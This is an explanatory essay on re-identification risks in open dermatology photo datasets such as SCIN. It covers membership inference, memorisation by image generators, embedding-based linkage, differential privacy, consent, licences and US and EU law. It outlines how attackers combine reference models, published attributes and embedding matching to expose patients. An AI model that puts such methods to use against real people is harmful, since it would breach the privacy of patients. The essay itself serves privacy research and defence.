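A restricted file is the most promising way to release full demographics. The Human Connectome Project's *HCP-YA Data Dictionary*, which describes a collection of brain scans from young adults, lists age in five-year bands but marks exact age, race, ethnicity and twin status as restricted. A publisher of skin photographs could similarly release the pictures to everyone and give the full demographic data, linked by case number, only to approved researchers.

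If the demographic answers were kept in a restricted file, a contributor's sister could still recognise the forearm in the open photographs, but she would have to look through far more of them. Fairness researchers would get unmasked answers, though they would have to wait for approval, as users of UK Biobank do. Developers who did not need the answers, such as those training a model to recognise hives, could download the photographs the same day.

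## What models trained on the photographs give away

Developers who download a collection of skin photographs often publish a model trained on it, which contains numbers and no image files, without republishing the photographs. The model's outputs can still reveal whose records the developer used, and an image generator can sometimes reproduce a training photograph.

### How a model's confidence reveals its training data

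Membership inference means testing whether a model's training set included a given person's data. It works because a model's predictions are usually slightly more confident for pictures in that set than for new ones.

Suppose a hospital keeps its photographs private but puts its diagnostic model on a website. Someone who has a copy of the woman's forearm picture uploads it, and the model returns "eczema, 92%". That number means little by itself, so the attacker trains reference models on similar pictures, some with hers included and some without. If the first group returns about 90% and the second about 70%, her picture was probably in the hospital's training set. For a typical picture of hives, the two groups might return 91% and 90%, which reveals almost nothing. (All these percentages are invented.)

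Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, a study published in Nature in June, measured how exposed each individual patient is to this attack. They used seven clinical datasets: two of chest X-rays and one each of mammograms, retinal images, heart recordings, emergency department records and skin photographs. For each dataset they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients, so that about 100 models had used any given patient's records and about 100 had not. They then calculated, for each record,

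AUC = Φ( (m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²) )

Here m₁ and s₁ are the average and spread of the confidence among models trained on the record, m₀ and s₀ are those for the other models, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the bell curve. Confidence is on a log-odds scale, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The AUC is the chance that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than one that was not. With a spread of 0.6 in both groups, the AUC is 0.94 for the forearm picture and 0.55 for the hives picture. Guessing would give 0.5. For patients with several records, the team used the highest score.

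Averaged over everyone in a dataset, the attack did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a small number of patients for whom it worked almost perfectly. A possible explanation, from theoretical work the team cites, is that a model can learn what a common rash looks like from thousands of pictures, but to get a very unusual one right it may have to rely on the one example it has seen.

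Knolle and colleagues ran the attack on an ordinary computer against two published chest X-ray models, using a third published model as the only reference. Across all patients, the AUC for distinguishing records used in training from those not used was 0.61 for one model and 0.65 for the other. The two groups of records came from different hospitals, so the attack may have succeeded partly by telling the hospitals apart.

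### The skin results

The skin photographs came from Fitzpatrick17k, which was drawn from two public atlases. Knolle and colleagues counted how many of its 16,523 pictures had an AUC of at least 0.95 for models of increasing size.

| Model | Pictures with near-perfect attack success |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | None |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, pictures 64 pixels wide | 1 in 1,000 |
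| Vision transformer, pictures 128 pixels wide | 1 in 10 |

The last model was also much better at diagnosis than the convolutional networks, so choosing the better model does not avoid the risk. Its developers had first trained it on more than 14 million everyday pictures, and the study does not separate the effects of that earlier training, the model's size and the sharper images.

Two features of the experiment push the skin figures in opposite directions. Fitzpatrick17k has no patient numbers, so the team treated every picture as a different person. It also contains thousands of duplicates, so a model meant to be trained without a picture may have been trained on its copy. This makes the two groups of models look more alike than they should and hides some of the exposure. In early trials on data with patient numbers, the team found the same effect when it split a patient's similar records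 between the groups.

*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation* (Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) shows that per-person scores come out too high when all the models train on overlapping parts of one fixed dataset. The models then vary less than they would if each developer had collected new data, so the gap between the two groups looks clearer than it is. When each model uses half the data, the paper's simple correction multiplies the fraction in the formula by √0.5, which lowers an AUC of 0.95 to about 0.88. This correction can go too far, because some of the variation comes from the training process and not from the choice of data. The finding that a few patients are far more exposed than average holds with or without the correction, but the figure of 1 in 10 for skin is uncertain.

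Small groups were over-represented among the most exposed 1% of records. In the emergency data, low-income patients on Medicaid appeared there more than twice as often as in the whole dataset, and Black patients 31% more often. Mammograms with findings suspicious for cancer appeared nearly 13 times as often, although the models predicted only breast density. Group size seems to explain part of this. If the same holds for skin photographs, the most exposed people would be those with rare conditions or very dark skin, whose answers small-cell suppression is meant to hide.

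### When membership is a secret

If a collection is open, a successful attack reveals something anyone can already look up. Someone who has the woman's picture can search SCIN's 10,408 files for it without a model, and will find her answers and the dermatologists' opinion beside it.

The attack matters when the pictures are not public. Google's researchers, for example, trained a diagnostic model on photographs that their agreements did not allow them to publish. If a publisher trained a model on everything contributors sent before screening it, the attack could reveal that somebody had submitted a picture the publisher later removed, such as one of the 331 submissions that Google excluded from SCIN for image safety. If a developer trained on unredacted originals, someone with a named photograph showing the face could use the model to confirm that it matches a cropped public version.

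The information revealed by membership in a training set depends on who the patients are. Knolle and colleagues point out that membership may be harmless if the model was trained on the general population, but membership in the training set of a model that predicts response to cancer immunotherapy reveals that a person has cancer. A dermatology model trained only on patients of an HIV clinic would be a similar case.

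The attacker's starting odds matter too. With an AUC of 0.95 and equal spreads of scores for members and non-members, an attacker who accepts a 1% false alarm rate will recognise half of the members, so a positive result multiplies the odds of membership by 50. If the attacker knows that the woman attended the hospital and that it used one patient in ten, a positive result makes her membership about 85% likely. If the starting chance is 1 in 50,000, as for a random adult's membership in SCIN, it rises only to about 1 in 1,000.

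An attacker may not always need the original record. A second paper from the same group, *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026), found that training on a patient's old records can change a model's predictions for that patient's later ones. This happened for 2.25% of later records with one type of model trained on emergency records, compared with 0.04% with a simpler type. It also happened for some heart recordings made more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

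This can harm a patient even when nobody attacks the model. When patients came back with a new condition, models trained on their earlier records were more likely to miss it. The team tested heart recordings, chest X-rays and health records, and models may learn much less about a patient's identity from a photograph of a short-lived rash than from an X-ray of her ribs. Still, a SCIN contributor might one day use an app trained on the dataset. Google separated the pictures from the accounts, which protects her privacy but leaves the app's developer no way to recognise her and warn her, so this error is harder to prevent.

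### Copies from image generators

Image generators can memorise training pictures, meaning that they sometimes produce close copies of them. The most common kind, a diffusion model, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an image. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues extracted over a thousand training images from leading diffusion models, including photographs of individual people.

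The rate at which generative models copy their training data varies widely in medical imaging. *RELICT-NI*, a study of synthetic brain scans, classed 90% of one generator's head CT scans as replicas of real ones, but only 10% of another's images of blood vessels. *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging* (2026) used a marked training sample and looked for the mark in the generated images. It found clear memorisation with eye images, while longer training on chest X-rays mainly made the generated images worse and less varied.

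Several conditions make copying more likely. According to *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis*, a review, it happens when the training set contains a picture or caption several times. Uschmann and colleagues found that it seems to especially affect generators that are fine-tuned or work from labels. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) adds that memorisation depends on how rare and distinctive a sample is. Skin collections meet all these conditions, since they contain duplicates and rare diseases, and developers often fine-tune a general generator on them.

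Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, measured how closely a diffusion model's images resembled the ones it was trained on. They know of no earlier measurement of this kind for skin lesions. They trained the model on 8,012 dermoscopic images from HAM10000, each processed about 3,000 times on average, and generated 275,472 new ones. They then scored each generated image's similarity to the closest training image, where 1 means identical embeddings. Seven generated images, or about 1 in 39,000, reached 0.97, and none reached 0.99.

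To interpret these scores, the team compared real photographs with one another. Of the real pairs that scored at least 0.97, 96% showed the same lesion, so the seven generated images that scored this high are probably very close to real ones. But only 10% of same-lesion pairs scored that high, so the number of copies could be well above seven. At a threshold of 0.93, 55% of same-lesion pairs passed, as did 7,666 generated images, though most real pairs that pass at this threshold show different lesions. The test cannot show how many copies it missed, because a generated copy differs from its source in other ways than two photographs of the same mole differ from each other.

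In the study, generated images from the setting closest to the real data were on average no closer to the training images than other real photographs were, which is reassuring. However, that setting also had the best standard quality score, so a developer who chooses images by that score will tend to choose the ones that most resemble real patients' pictures.

Automatic checks for copies also work less well on skin images. *LCMem* (Dombrowski, Nützel and Kainz, 2025) presents a network that finds generated images that reproduce a training picture or show the same person. Set to reject 5% of new images, the network found 91% to 96% of distorted copies in two chest X-ray collections but under 3% in the 2020 ISIC release, where a simple perceptual hash found about half.

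If the original is public, a generated copy gives an attacker almost nothing new, since it shows the same forearm with the same patches. The risk is that the copy will circulate without the publisher's licence, and that users who think it shows no real person may handle it carelessly. If the original is in a restricted collection, a copy is a breach, because it gives a patient's picture to someone the publisher never approved.

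A model's copy of a photograph also matters when the publisher later withdraws the original. Suppose a publisher finds a tattoo that the reviewers missed and replaces the file. Anyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the corrected version, but a generator trained on the first version might still produce the tattoo. People who kept the old file already have a better copy. The generator could reveal the tattoo to people who downloaded the collection later, although they could not be sure that a tattoo in a generated picture was real.

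### Matching pictures through embeddings

A hospital might publish embeddings instead of photographs, since developers can train a diagnostic model directly on these lists of numbers. This does not guarantee anonymity. In brain-scan experiments, Bajar and colleagues used embeddings to match scans of the same patient, although nobody had trained the five networks to recognise people. The team also predicted patients' recorded sex from the embeddings alone, with a balanced accuracy of 91% in one dataset and 95.5% in the other.

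Models may match some images mostly by similar equipment and settings rather than by anatomy. Bajar and colleagues describe an earlier study that retrieved patients from embeddings of eye images and chest X-rays, and a reply that questioned whether this partly explained the matches.

Dombrowski and colleagues ran the closest equivalent for skin, on the 2020 ISIC release. The best network had an AUC of 0.95 when judging whether two pictures came from the same patient. When the task was to search the whole collection for a patient who was not in the training data, no method scored above 0.55, barely better than guessing. The team's own network stayed above 0.87 on the four other collections, which held faces, chest X-rays and CT scans. The team thinks the skin scores were low because a picture of a single lesion shows little of the patient's identity. The gap between 0.95 and 0.55 is again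 the difference between verification and identification, and shared skin tone or clinic equipment may account for some of the higher score.

This is good evidence that a stranger cannot use today's embeddings to match most dermoscopic pictures to other pictures of the same people. But these studies did not test ordinary photographs, where a scar, a hand or a kitchen may also be visible, so SCIN's wider shots could be easier to match.

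Embeddings can also link a picture to text. Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, considered an attacker who has a set of de-identified chest X-rays and a separate set of the radiologists' reports. They used eight public models that place pictures and text in the same embedding space to match each X-ray to its report. The best model ranked the correct report first for only 0.40% of the X-rays.

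The attacker did far better by using the published attributes and skipping hard cases. In one collection, the team kept only reports that matched the patient's sex, five-year age band and X-ray direction, which left a median of 327 candidates. It then counted only the 100 matches with the widest margin between the first- and second-ranked reports.

| Method, in the same collection | Correct among its 100 most confident matches |
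|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% |
| Attributes alone | 25% |
| Model and attributes | 68% |
| Model and attributes, with about five times as many reports | 37% |
| Model and attributes, with 5% errors in each attribute | 41% |

Adding the year of the X-ray to the filter left a median of 24 candidates, and 99 of the 100 matches were then correct. The 68 correct links came from more than 25,000 X-rays, so this attack reliably exposes a few people but not most.

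The equivalent for SCIN would be to match its pictures to forum posts that describe a rash, after filtering by age band and sex. No one seems to have tried it. The study did include a dermatology model, MONET, but only as a control on X-rays, where it did little better than guessing, as expected. A radiologist's report also describes one particular image in detail, whereas a forum post is short and vague. The X-ray experiment is still a strong reason to judge published attributes together with the models an attacker could use, since either one alone looked much safer than the combination.

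### A limit on what one person can change

Differential privacy, the cap on how much any one person's data can affect a model, is the main defence with a mathematical guarantee. During training, the developer calculates how each record would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment larger than a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total, so that no single record stands out. For any possible result,

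chance with her data ≤ e^ε × chance without her data + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure and ε sets the strength of the protection. With ε = 1, a result that would occur 10% of the time without the woman's picture can occur at most about 27% of the time with it. An attacker who began with even odds that she was in the training set could become at most about 73% sure.

The cap has to apply to each person rather than each picture. If ε is 1 for each picture and she contributed three, her protection weakens to ε = 3, and the attacker could become about 95% sure. Knolle and colleagues tested differential privacy on heart recordings and mammograms and found that stronger settings reduced the attack's success. But at ε = 1, some patients with several records were still more exposed than the guarantee for a single record would allow. A developer using SCIN, where contributors could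 send three views, would have to apply the cap to each contribution as a whole.

Researchers disagree about how much differential privacy reduces accuracy. Knolle and colleagues cite work in which strong guarantees reduced accuracy very little, yet they also consider a trade-off between privacy and performance inevitable, particularly for rare diseases. Both can be true, because a model's average score barely changes if it gets worse only at conditions that few patients have. Developers of skin models often want open data for those conditions. Dombrowski and colleagues consider differential privacy impractical for generators of high-resolution images because the noise it adds degrades the results too much.

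Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted these tools. The team also advises assessing the risk to each patient before releasing a model and controlling who can use it, according to the Technical University of Munich (2026). Training one model across several hospitals without pooling their pictures does not replace these measures, because the attack works on the finished model.

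Differential privacy also covers only what the protected model reveals about its training data. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues note that their attack matches records the attacker already has, including records the protected model was not trained on. The guarantee helps a hospital a lot if it publishes a model and keeps its photographs private. It does not protect the woman whose forearm appears in SCIN, because anyone can download the picture and look at the scar.

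## How far consent, licences and the law hold back re-identification

None of the technical safeguards stops someone who already knows a patient's scar from recognising it in a photograph. A rule against re-identification might, if that person accepted it when downloading the files or if breaking it carries a legal penalty. Publishers can also point out that contributors agreed to the risk. How well these protections work depends on whom they bind and whether anyone would notice a breach.

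### What SCIN's contributors agreed to

Google was open about how one-sided its offer was. It told contributors that it would not pay them and that the dermatologists labelling the pictures would not diagnose them or contact them about anything they found. Before the release, Google could use the pictures only for quality checks and preparation. Afterwards it could use them for its own products, like anyone else.

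Google separated the pictures from the accounts that contributors used to consent, but the consent record still lists who took part. Someone who obtained the list through a leak or a court order could put the chance that a particular person on it was in SCIN at roughly seven in eight, the share of submissions that were published, up from about 1 in 50,000. Google has a good reason to keep the record, because it may have to prove consent, but it should guard the list as carefully as the pictures.

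Google also said that the contractors who removed spam and identifying details received no information about who the contributors were. But the contractors received the unredacted pictures, so they saw any identifying details they covered, such as a name on a pharmacy bag.

Consent also assumes that the person agreeing is the person in the picture. Google asked people not to submit pictures on behalf of anyone else, but it had no way to check whose forearm it was. A former partner could have submitted the woman's picture without her knowing about it or being warned of the risk.

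### Why contributors cannot withdraw

Google cut the link between each contributor's account and pictures at submission. This protects contributors if the data leaks, but it also means Google cannot find and delete a person's pictures if they later change their mind.

A publisher could avoid much of this conflict. When the woman submits her pictures, the website could show her a random code of 12 letters and digits. The publisher would store the code next to the pictures but not next to her account, and she would type it in if she wanted to withdraw. With 32 possible symbols in each place, there are

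32¹² ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁸

codes, so nobody could guess hers. A thief who stole the publisher's files would find codes without names. The drawbacks are that many people would lose their codes, and that a relative who found the code could use it to confirm which record was hers if the publisher's files also leaked.

She could also send Google one of her original photographs, and a near-duplicate search would probably find it among the 10,408 files. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already has a similar rule. An organisation does not have to keep identifying information just to answer requests, but it must respond if a person supplies enough information to find their data. SCIN's contributors all lived in the United States, so they probably cannot rely on this rule.

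Both methods would remove only Google's copy. The best time to withdraw would have been between the last submission in late 2023 and the release in 2024, when nobody outside the project had the files. Contributors would still get most of the benefit of withdrawal if a publisher offered it only during that period.

### What people accept when they are asked

Most evidence on patients' wishes comes from surveys about health information in general or about clinical photography, and little of it concerns photographs for AI. Seastedt and colleagues describe a study in which most patients wanted to know how others would use their health information. They were comfortable sharing it with their own hospital but not with companies. Women and younger patients wanted more control than men and older patients did.

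About two thirds of the SCIN contributors who gave their sex were women, and 52% of those who gave their age were under 40. These volunteers may care less about control than others of their age and sex. Only 6.4% of people who clicked on the advertisement submitted pictures, but this is weak evidence of concern about privacy, because the rest may have been busy or put off by the form.

Khorsandi and colleagues found that patients generally support photography for their own care but are less sure about teaching and research, especially when the picture is intimate or identifiable. The commentators they reviewed therefore recommend asking separately about each use. Papers on AI for burns often mention ethics approval and de-identification but leave it unclear whether patients knew about the AI work. SCIN did better, since Google asked for consent to this one dataset and explained that developers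 would probably train models on it.

As Khorsandi and colleagues summarise it, the American Medical Association's code of ethics applies the demanding test mentioned earlier to pictures on social media. Patients must not be able to recognise themselves, and the code extends this to their acquaintances, who must not be able to recognise them either. The woman's consent would not help her picture pass this test.

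Consent can make an open release fair to the contributor who accepted the risk, but it does not make the photograph harder to re-identify. Someone who consented in 2023 had no way to judge what an AI agent could do in 2026.

### Who can enforce a licence

The SCIN Data Use License bans attempts to re-identify contributors, but Google told contributors that open access means free access to information and "unrestricted use of electronic resources for ...".

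The licence is an agreement between Google and whoever downloads the files. If a user broke it, Google could sue for breach of contract or demand that the user delete the data, though it would struggle to show that the breach had cost it much money. The woman would have lost more, but she is not a party to the licence. She could argue in court that Google wrote the ban for her benefit, and a judge might or might not agree.

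Someone also has to notice the breach. Google can act if a data seller publishes a list of names, but it won't find out if a patient's sister recognises the forearm while looking through the pictures at home.

The ban also becomes weaker as copies spread. One user's copy of Google Research's dataset on Hugging Face is labelled CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets anybody share and adapt a work if they credit its source. The copy's description does not mention the ban. Somebody who downloads it may never see Google's terms and could reasonably argue that they never agreed to them.

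A list of skin datasets that Layered Labs compiled on Hugging Face includes three collections that another account derived from SCIN: one of raw images, one of embeddings, and one of questions and answers about the pictures. Each new publisher has to decide whether to pass on the original conditions, and a mistake by one publisher affects everyone who later copies from it.

Other publishers use similar clauses. KAUST, a university in Saudi Arabia, forbids any attempt to identify the people in SkinCAP, its collection of captioned skin pictures. One passage of the terms names a different dataset, Diverse Dermatology Images, which suggests that KAUST reused an older text. Many SkinCAP pictures come from Fitzpatrick17k, which took its photographs from public atlases, so someone could avoid KAUST's ban by getting those pictures elsewhere.

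Some repositories don't make their rules against re-identification legally binding. SBGrid Data Bank, a repository used mainly by structural biologists, asks users in its *Policies, Terms of Use and Guidelines* not to identify research subjects or publish connections between datasets that could identify someone. But its operators state that these norms are not a contract and that downloading data creates no legal duty to follow them.

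A legal ban applies even to people who never saw the licence. In the United Kingdom, it is a criminal offence to knowingly or recklessly re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for it. Parliament included a defence for people who test whether de-identification works, if they report what they find. SCIN's licence bans all attempts, so even a researcher measuring the risk in good faith would need Google's permission. A publisher could add the British exception to its licence at no cost.

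### Photographs under American law

The main American law on medical privacy is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Its privacy rule gives hospitals two ways to de-identify a record. Under the first, known as safe harbour, the hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier.

| Identifier on the list | Where it may appear in a skin photograph |
|---|---|
| Full-face photographs and comparable images | A wide shot of a rash on the cheek |
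| Biometric identifiers, including fingerprints | A sharp close-up of a palm or fingertip |
| Dates more exact than the year | EXIF data, file name |
| Places smaller than a state, with an exception for the first digits of some ZIP codes | GPS position |
| Device identifiers and serial numbers | The camera's maker notes |
| Names and medical record numbers | A label beside the wound |
| Any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code | Possibly a tattoo or an unusual scar |

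Most items on the list are better suited to forms than to pictures. A hospital can delete a date without judging whether it is revealing, but the last item requires that judgement. The health department's guidance gives the example of a record that lists a patient's occupation as the current president of a named university. A thin scar on a woman's wrist is harder to classify, because her sister would recognise her from it immediately but a stranger would not.

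Safe harbour's second condition is that the hospital must not actually know that someone could use the remaining information to identify the patient. Under the guidance, having read about re-identification methods in general does not count as actual knowledge. A hospital could therefore read the study that matched chest X-rays with 99.6% accuracy and still release X-rays under safe harbour. For the same reason, safe harbour gives little protection against new matching software.

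The second route, expert determination, fits photographs better. A person with suitable statistical training assesses whether the risk of identification is very small, given who will receive the data and what other information they could reasonably obtain. The expert must document the methods and results. HIPAA does not define "very small" numerically, and experts often limit their approval to a few years because conditions change.

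For a restricted dataset, the expert can describe the recipients, but an open release could reach anyone, including relatives, journalists and data sellers. An expert who considered this wider audience might approve a close-up of a bare forearm but reject the wider shot from the same contribution. The expert could also require a test like the one suggested earlier, in which an AI agent tries to identify volunteers from their pictures.

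HIPAA no longer applies to a record that meets either of its de-identification standards, so the Act does not punish an outsider who works out the patient's name.

HIPAA also generally does not cover a company that collects pictures directly from the public. It binds health insurers, claims clearinghouses, most healthcare providers, and the businesses that handle patient data for them. Google collected SCIN's pictures from volunteers, not on behalf of a hospital, so it did not have to use either route. An ethics board at Advarra, a company that reviews research, did approve the study, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. If Google had promised to remove metadata and then left it in, the commission could have treated the promise as deceptive. The commission has also advised companies that release de-identified data to commit publicly not to re-identify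 it and to bind recipients to the same promise, which resembles what SCIN's licence does.

Some states have tried to protect health data held by companies outside HIPAA. Washington's My Health My Data Act gives people rights over such data, including the right to have it deleted. But the law excludes data used in public-interest research that an ethics board approves and oversees, so it might well not cover a project like SCIN.

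A US Justice Department rule, in force since April 2025, restricts bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to buyers linked to China, Russia and four other countries, even if the seller has anonymised or encrypted the data. The department reasons that a hostile government may be able to combine datasets and recover the names. For health data, the rule applies to transfers covering more than 10,000 people in a year, about twice the number in SCIN. It exempts data already lawfully available in unrestricted, open-access repositories. A company that sold 20,000 de-identified skin photographs to a Chinese buyer could therefore break the rule, although the same buyer could download an open collection of that size for free.

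### Whose point of view counts in Europe

GDPR treats information as personal data if it relates to a person whom somebody could identify by means reasonably likely to be used, and it has no list of identifiers to remove. A picture of a person relates to that person by its content, so arguments about photographs are nearly always about whether somebody could identify the person.

Whether a picture counts as personal data can depend on who holds it. In the leading case, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed Spanish bank, for comments. It passed some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte under codes instead of names, and some of the people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release of 4 September 2025, *Judgment of the Court in Case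 C-413/23 P* (2025), coded data are not automatically personal data for everybody, because the codes may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. But the board still had to tell people about the recipients, since it could identify the people commenting when it collected their comments. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, reads the judgment as support for the view that the same information can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another.

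If a European hospital photographs a woman's forearm, replaces her name with a code and sends the picture to a software company that has no way to trace her, the picture may be anonymous for the company but personal data for the hospital. The hospital should still have told her, when it took the picture, that the company would receive it. If the company was only labelling pictures on the hospital's instructions, the European Data Protection Board would treat the picture as personal data for the company too, because it would assess the picture from the hospital's position.

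The EDPB advises publishers to consider who will have access to the data. Its example is an earlier case about a press release sent to journalists, including investigative ones, so the court had to ask what a skilled investigator could find out. The publisher of a collection that anyone can download would have to consider skilled investigators and also, it seems, a patient's sister.

Under the draft guidelines, data are safely anonymous if nobody can isolate a record, link it to other records or infer something about the person from it. A collection of ordinary skin photographs will probably fail the first criterion, because a sharp picture of an arm is unlikely to match anyone else's. Data that fail may still be anonymous, so the publisher must then examine whether anybody could use the isolated record to single out the person in real life. A photograph of an unmarked forearm might pass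 that examination, but one showing an unusual scar might not.

If the pictures are still personal data, a European publisher needs a legal basis for publishing health data, a problem that Google avoided. The obvious basis is explicit consent, but people may withdraw consent under GDPR at any time, and a publisher cannot fully honour a withdrawal after an open release. Open release is therefore much easier to defend legally if the pictures are anonymous, which gives publishers an incentive to say that they are.

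The EDPB's guidelines, which replace an opinion from 2014, are still a draft. The public consultation ends on 30 October 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The board does not expect organisations that relied on the old opinion to repeat their assessments, but it recommends checking the likelihood of re-identification from time to time.

### The proposal to change the definition

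In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing the relative view into GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. According to Millendorf's *The EU Digital Omnibus Regulation*, the draft would add three sentences to the definition of personal data. In substance, the first two would make information non-personal for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. The third would add that the information does not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might be able to identify someone.

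The third sentence would have mattered most for open photographs. A publisher that had deleted its originals and cut every link to the patients could have argued that the collection was not personal data in its hands, even though someone downloading it would recognise an arm. The risk would then have passed to whoever made the identification, who might be a relative acting privately and so outside GDPR.

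The change met resistance from national governments. A draft dated 20 February 2026, which Cyprus circulated as chair of the Council, removed the new definition (IAPP, *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*, 2026). In comments from March, France and Poland welcomed the deletion, though Poland remained open to dealing with the issue in some other way (Table.Media, *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B*, 2026). The next version, from 21 May, still left the definition out, and the package was before the Council in June (Truth on the Market, *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, 2026). The existing definition and the court's reading of it were therefore still the law at that point.

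### A legal ban with a permit system

The European Health Data Space, a 2025 regulation on sharing health records, combines controlled access with a legal ban on re-identification. Its rules for research mostly apply from 2029. Researchers will apply to a national body for a permit and analyse the data in a secure environment, from which they may take only anonymous results. Hospitals and other data holders must supply data for approved projects, so access will not depend only on their willingness to share.

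Article 61(3) forbids users to re-identify people. In the Table.Media collection, one government cited it as a model for GDPR. The regulation sets fines for breaking the ban of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the authorities know who the users are because they issued the permits. Patients can also opt out at any time without giving a reason. Opting out does not affect permits already granted, but it applies to later ones because hospitals still know whose record is whose.

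This is a much stronger legal protection than SCIN's licence, but it covers only data that researchers obtain through the system. If a hospital publishes its photographs openly because it considers them anonymous, nobody needs a permit to download them. The ban may also have little effect on someone outside Europe who holds a copy.

### What the record shows about actual cases

Seastedt and colleagues found no case in US news coverage of someone re-identifying a person from open health data. They also cite a systematic review which found that attacks on health data rarely succeeded when publishers had de-identified it to modern standards, and an analysis of more than a million patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center which estimated that the risk was low given what attackers could realistically do. These findings mostly concern tables of health records rather than photographs.

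The lack of news reports is also better evidence against bulk attacks than against recognition by acquaintances, as noted earlier, and a rough calculation shows how large the difference could be. Suppose that an attack naming thousands of patients would reach the news 90% of the time, and that a relative's recognition of one person would do so 1% of the time. (Both rates are invented.) Compare the chance of finding no reports under two assumptions:

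- one bulk attack had taken place: 1 − 0.90 = 10%
- relatives had recognised 50 people: 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61%

At these rates, all 50 recognitions would go unreported more often than not.

The known cases involving photographs support this. Some patients' names appeared in their surgeons' file names, and Lapine found her own face in AI training data. These cases became known because the people affected discovered the exposure themselves or somebody told them.

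Publishers could learn more by asking contributors. If Google has kept its record of who consented, it could write to all of them and ask whether anyone had ever connected them with the dataset. It would not need to know which pictures were theirs. If 1,000 contributors replied and none reported a case, a standard rule of thumb puts the true rate below about

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

with 95% confidence, or about 15 of the 5,033. People who were recognised without learning of it would still be missing, and those who replied might not be typical. Even so, this would be better evidence than a search of the news.

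### Mishandling inside hospitals

Patients' information can also be exposed without anyone re-identifying them. On 5 November 2026, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York announced that people it did not name had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research, without the patients' permission and against its policies. Stempniak (2026), in *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, reports that the institution learned of this on 6 September. The information included medical record numbers, scan identification numbers, dates and times of service, and diagnoses, but not names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

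Removing the names did not de-identify these records, because they still contained record numbers and exact dates, both of which are on HIPAA's list of identifiers. Anyone with access to the hospital's system could look up the patient in seconds. An AI company without that access might not be able to identify anyone from the same numbers, which is the situation the European court described. Weill Cornell found no evidence that anyone had misused the data or that unauthorised people had gained access. It suspended the research and asked for everything entered to be deleted, but the request does not prove that every copy is gone.

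A few weeks earlier, Johns Hopkins had alerted 3,182 patients, and offered credit monitoring, after a worker uploaded their data to an AI tool it had not approved (Diaz, 2026, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*). Such cases are probably not rare. Seastedt and colleagues analysed two years of American breach reports and found that 72% involved hacking and 21% involved unauthorised disclosure, the second most common type.

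Neither hospital had published a dataset, so if anything these cases weaken the assumption that patients are safe when a hospital keeps its photographs private. They are not evidence that open release is dangerous. A reviewer who puts unredacted pictures into an unapproved AI tool to speed up the work could expose more than the finished dataset would. Publishers can reduce this risk by approving suitable tools in advance, keeping the original photographs on systems that block uploads, and deleting them once the redacted versions are final.

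A hospital can at least notify the people affected. Johns Hopkins could write to 3,182 patients because it knew whose data the worker had uploaded. If someone found an uncovered tattoo in SCIN, Google could replace the file but would have no way to notify the person photographed.
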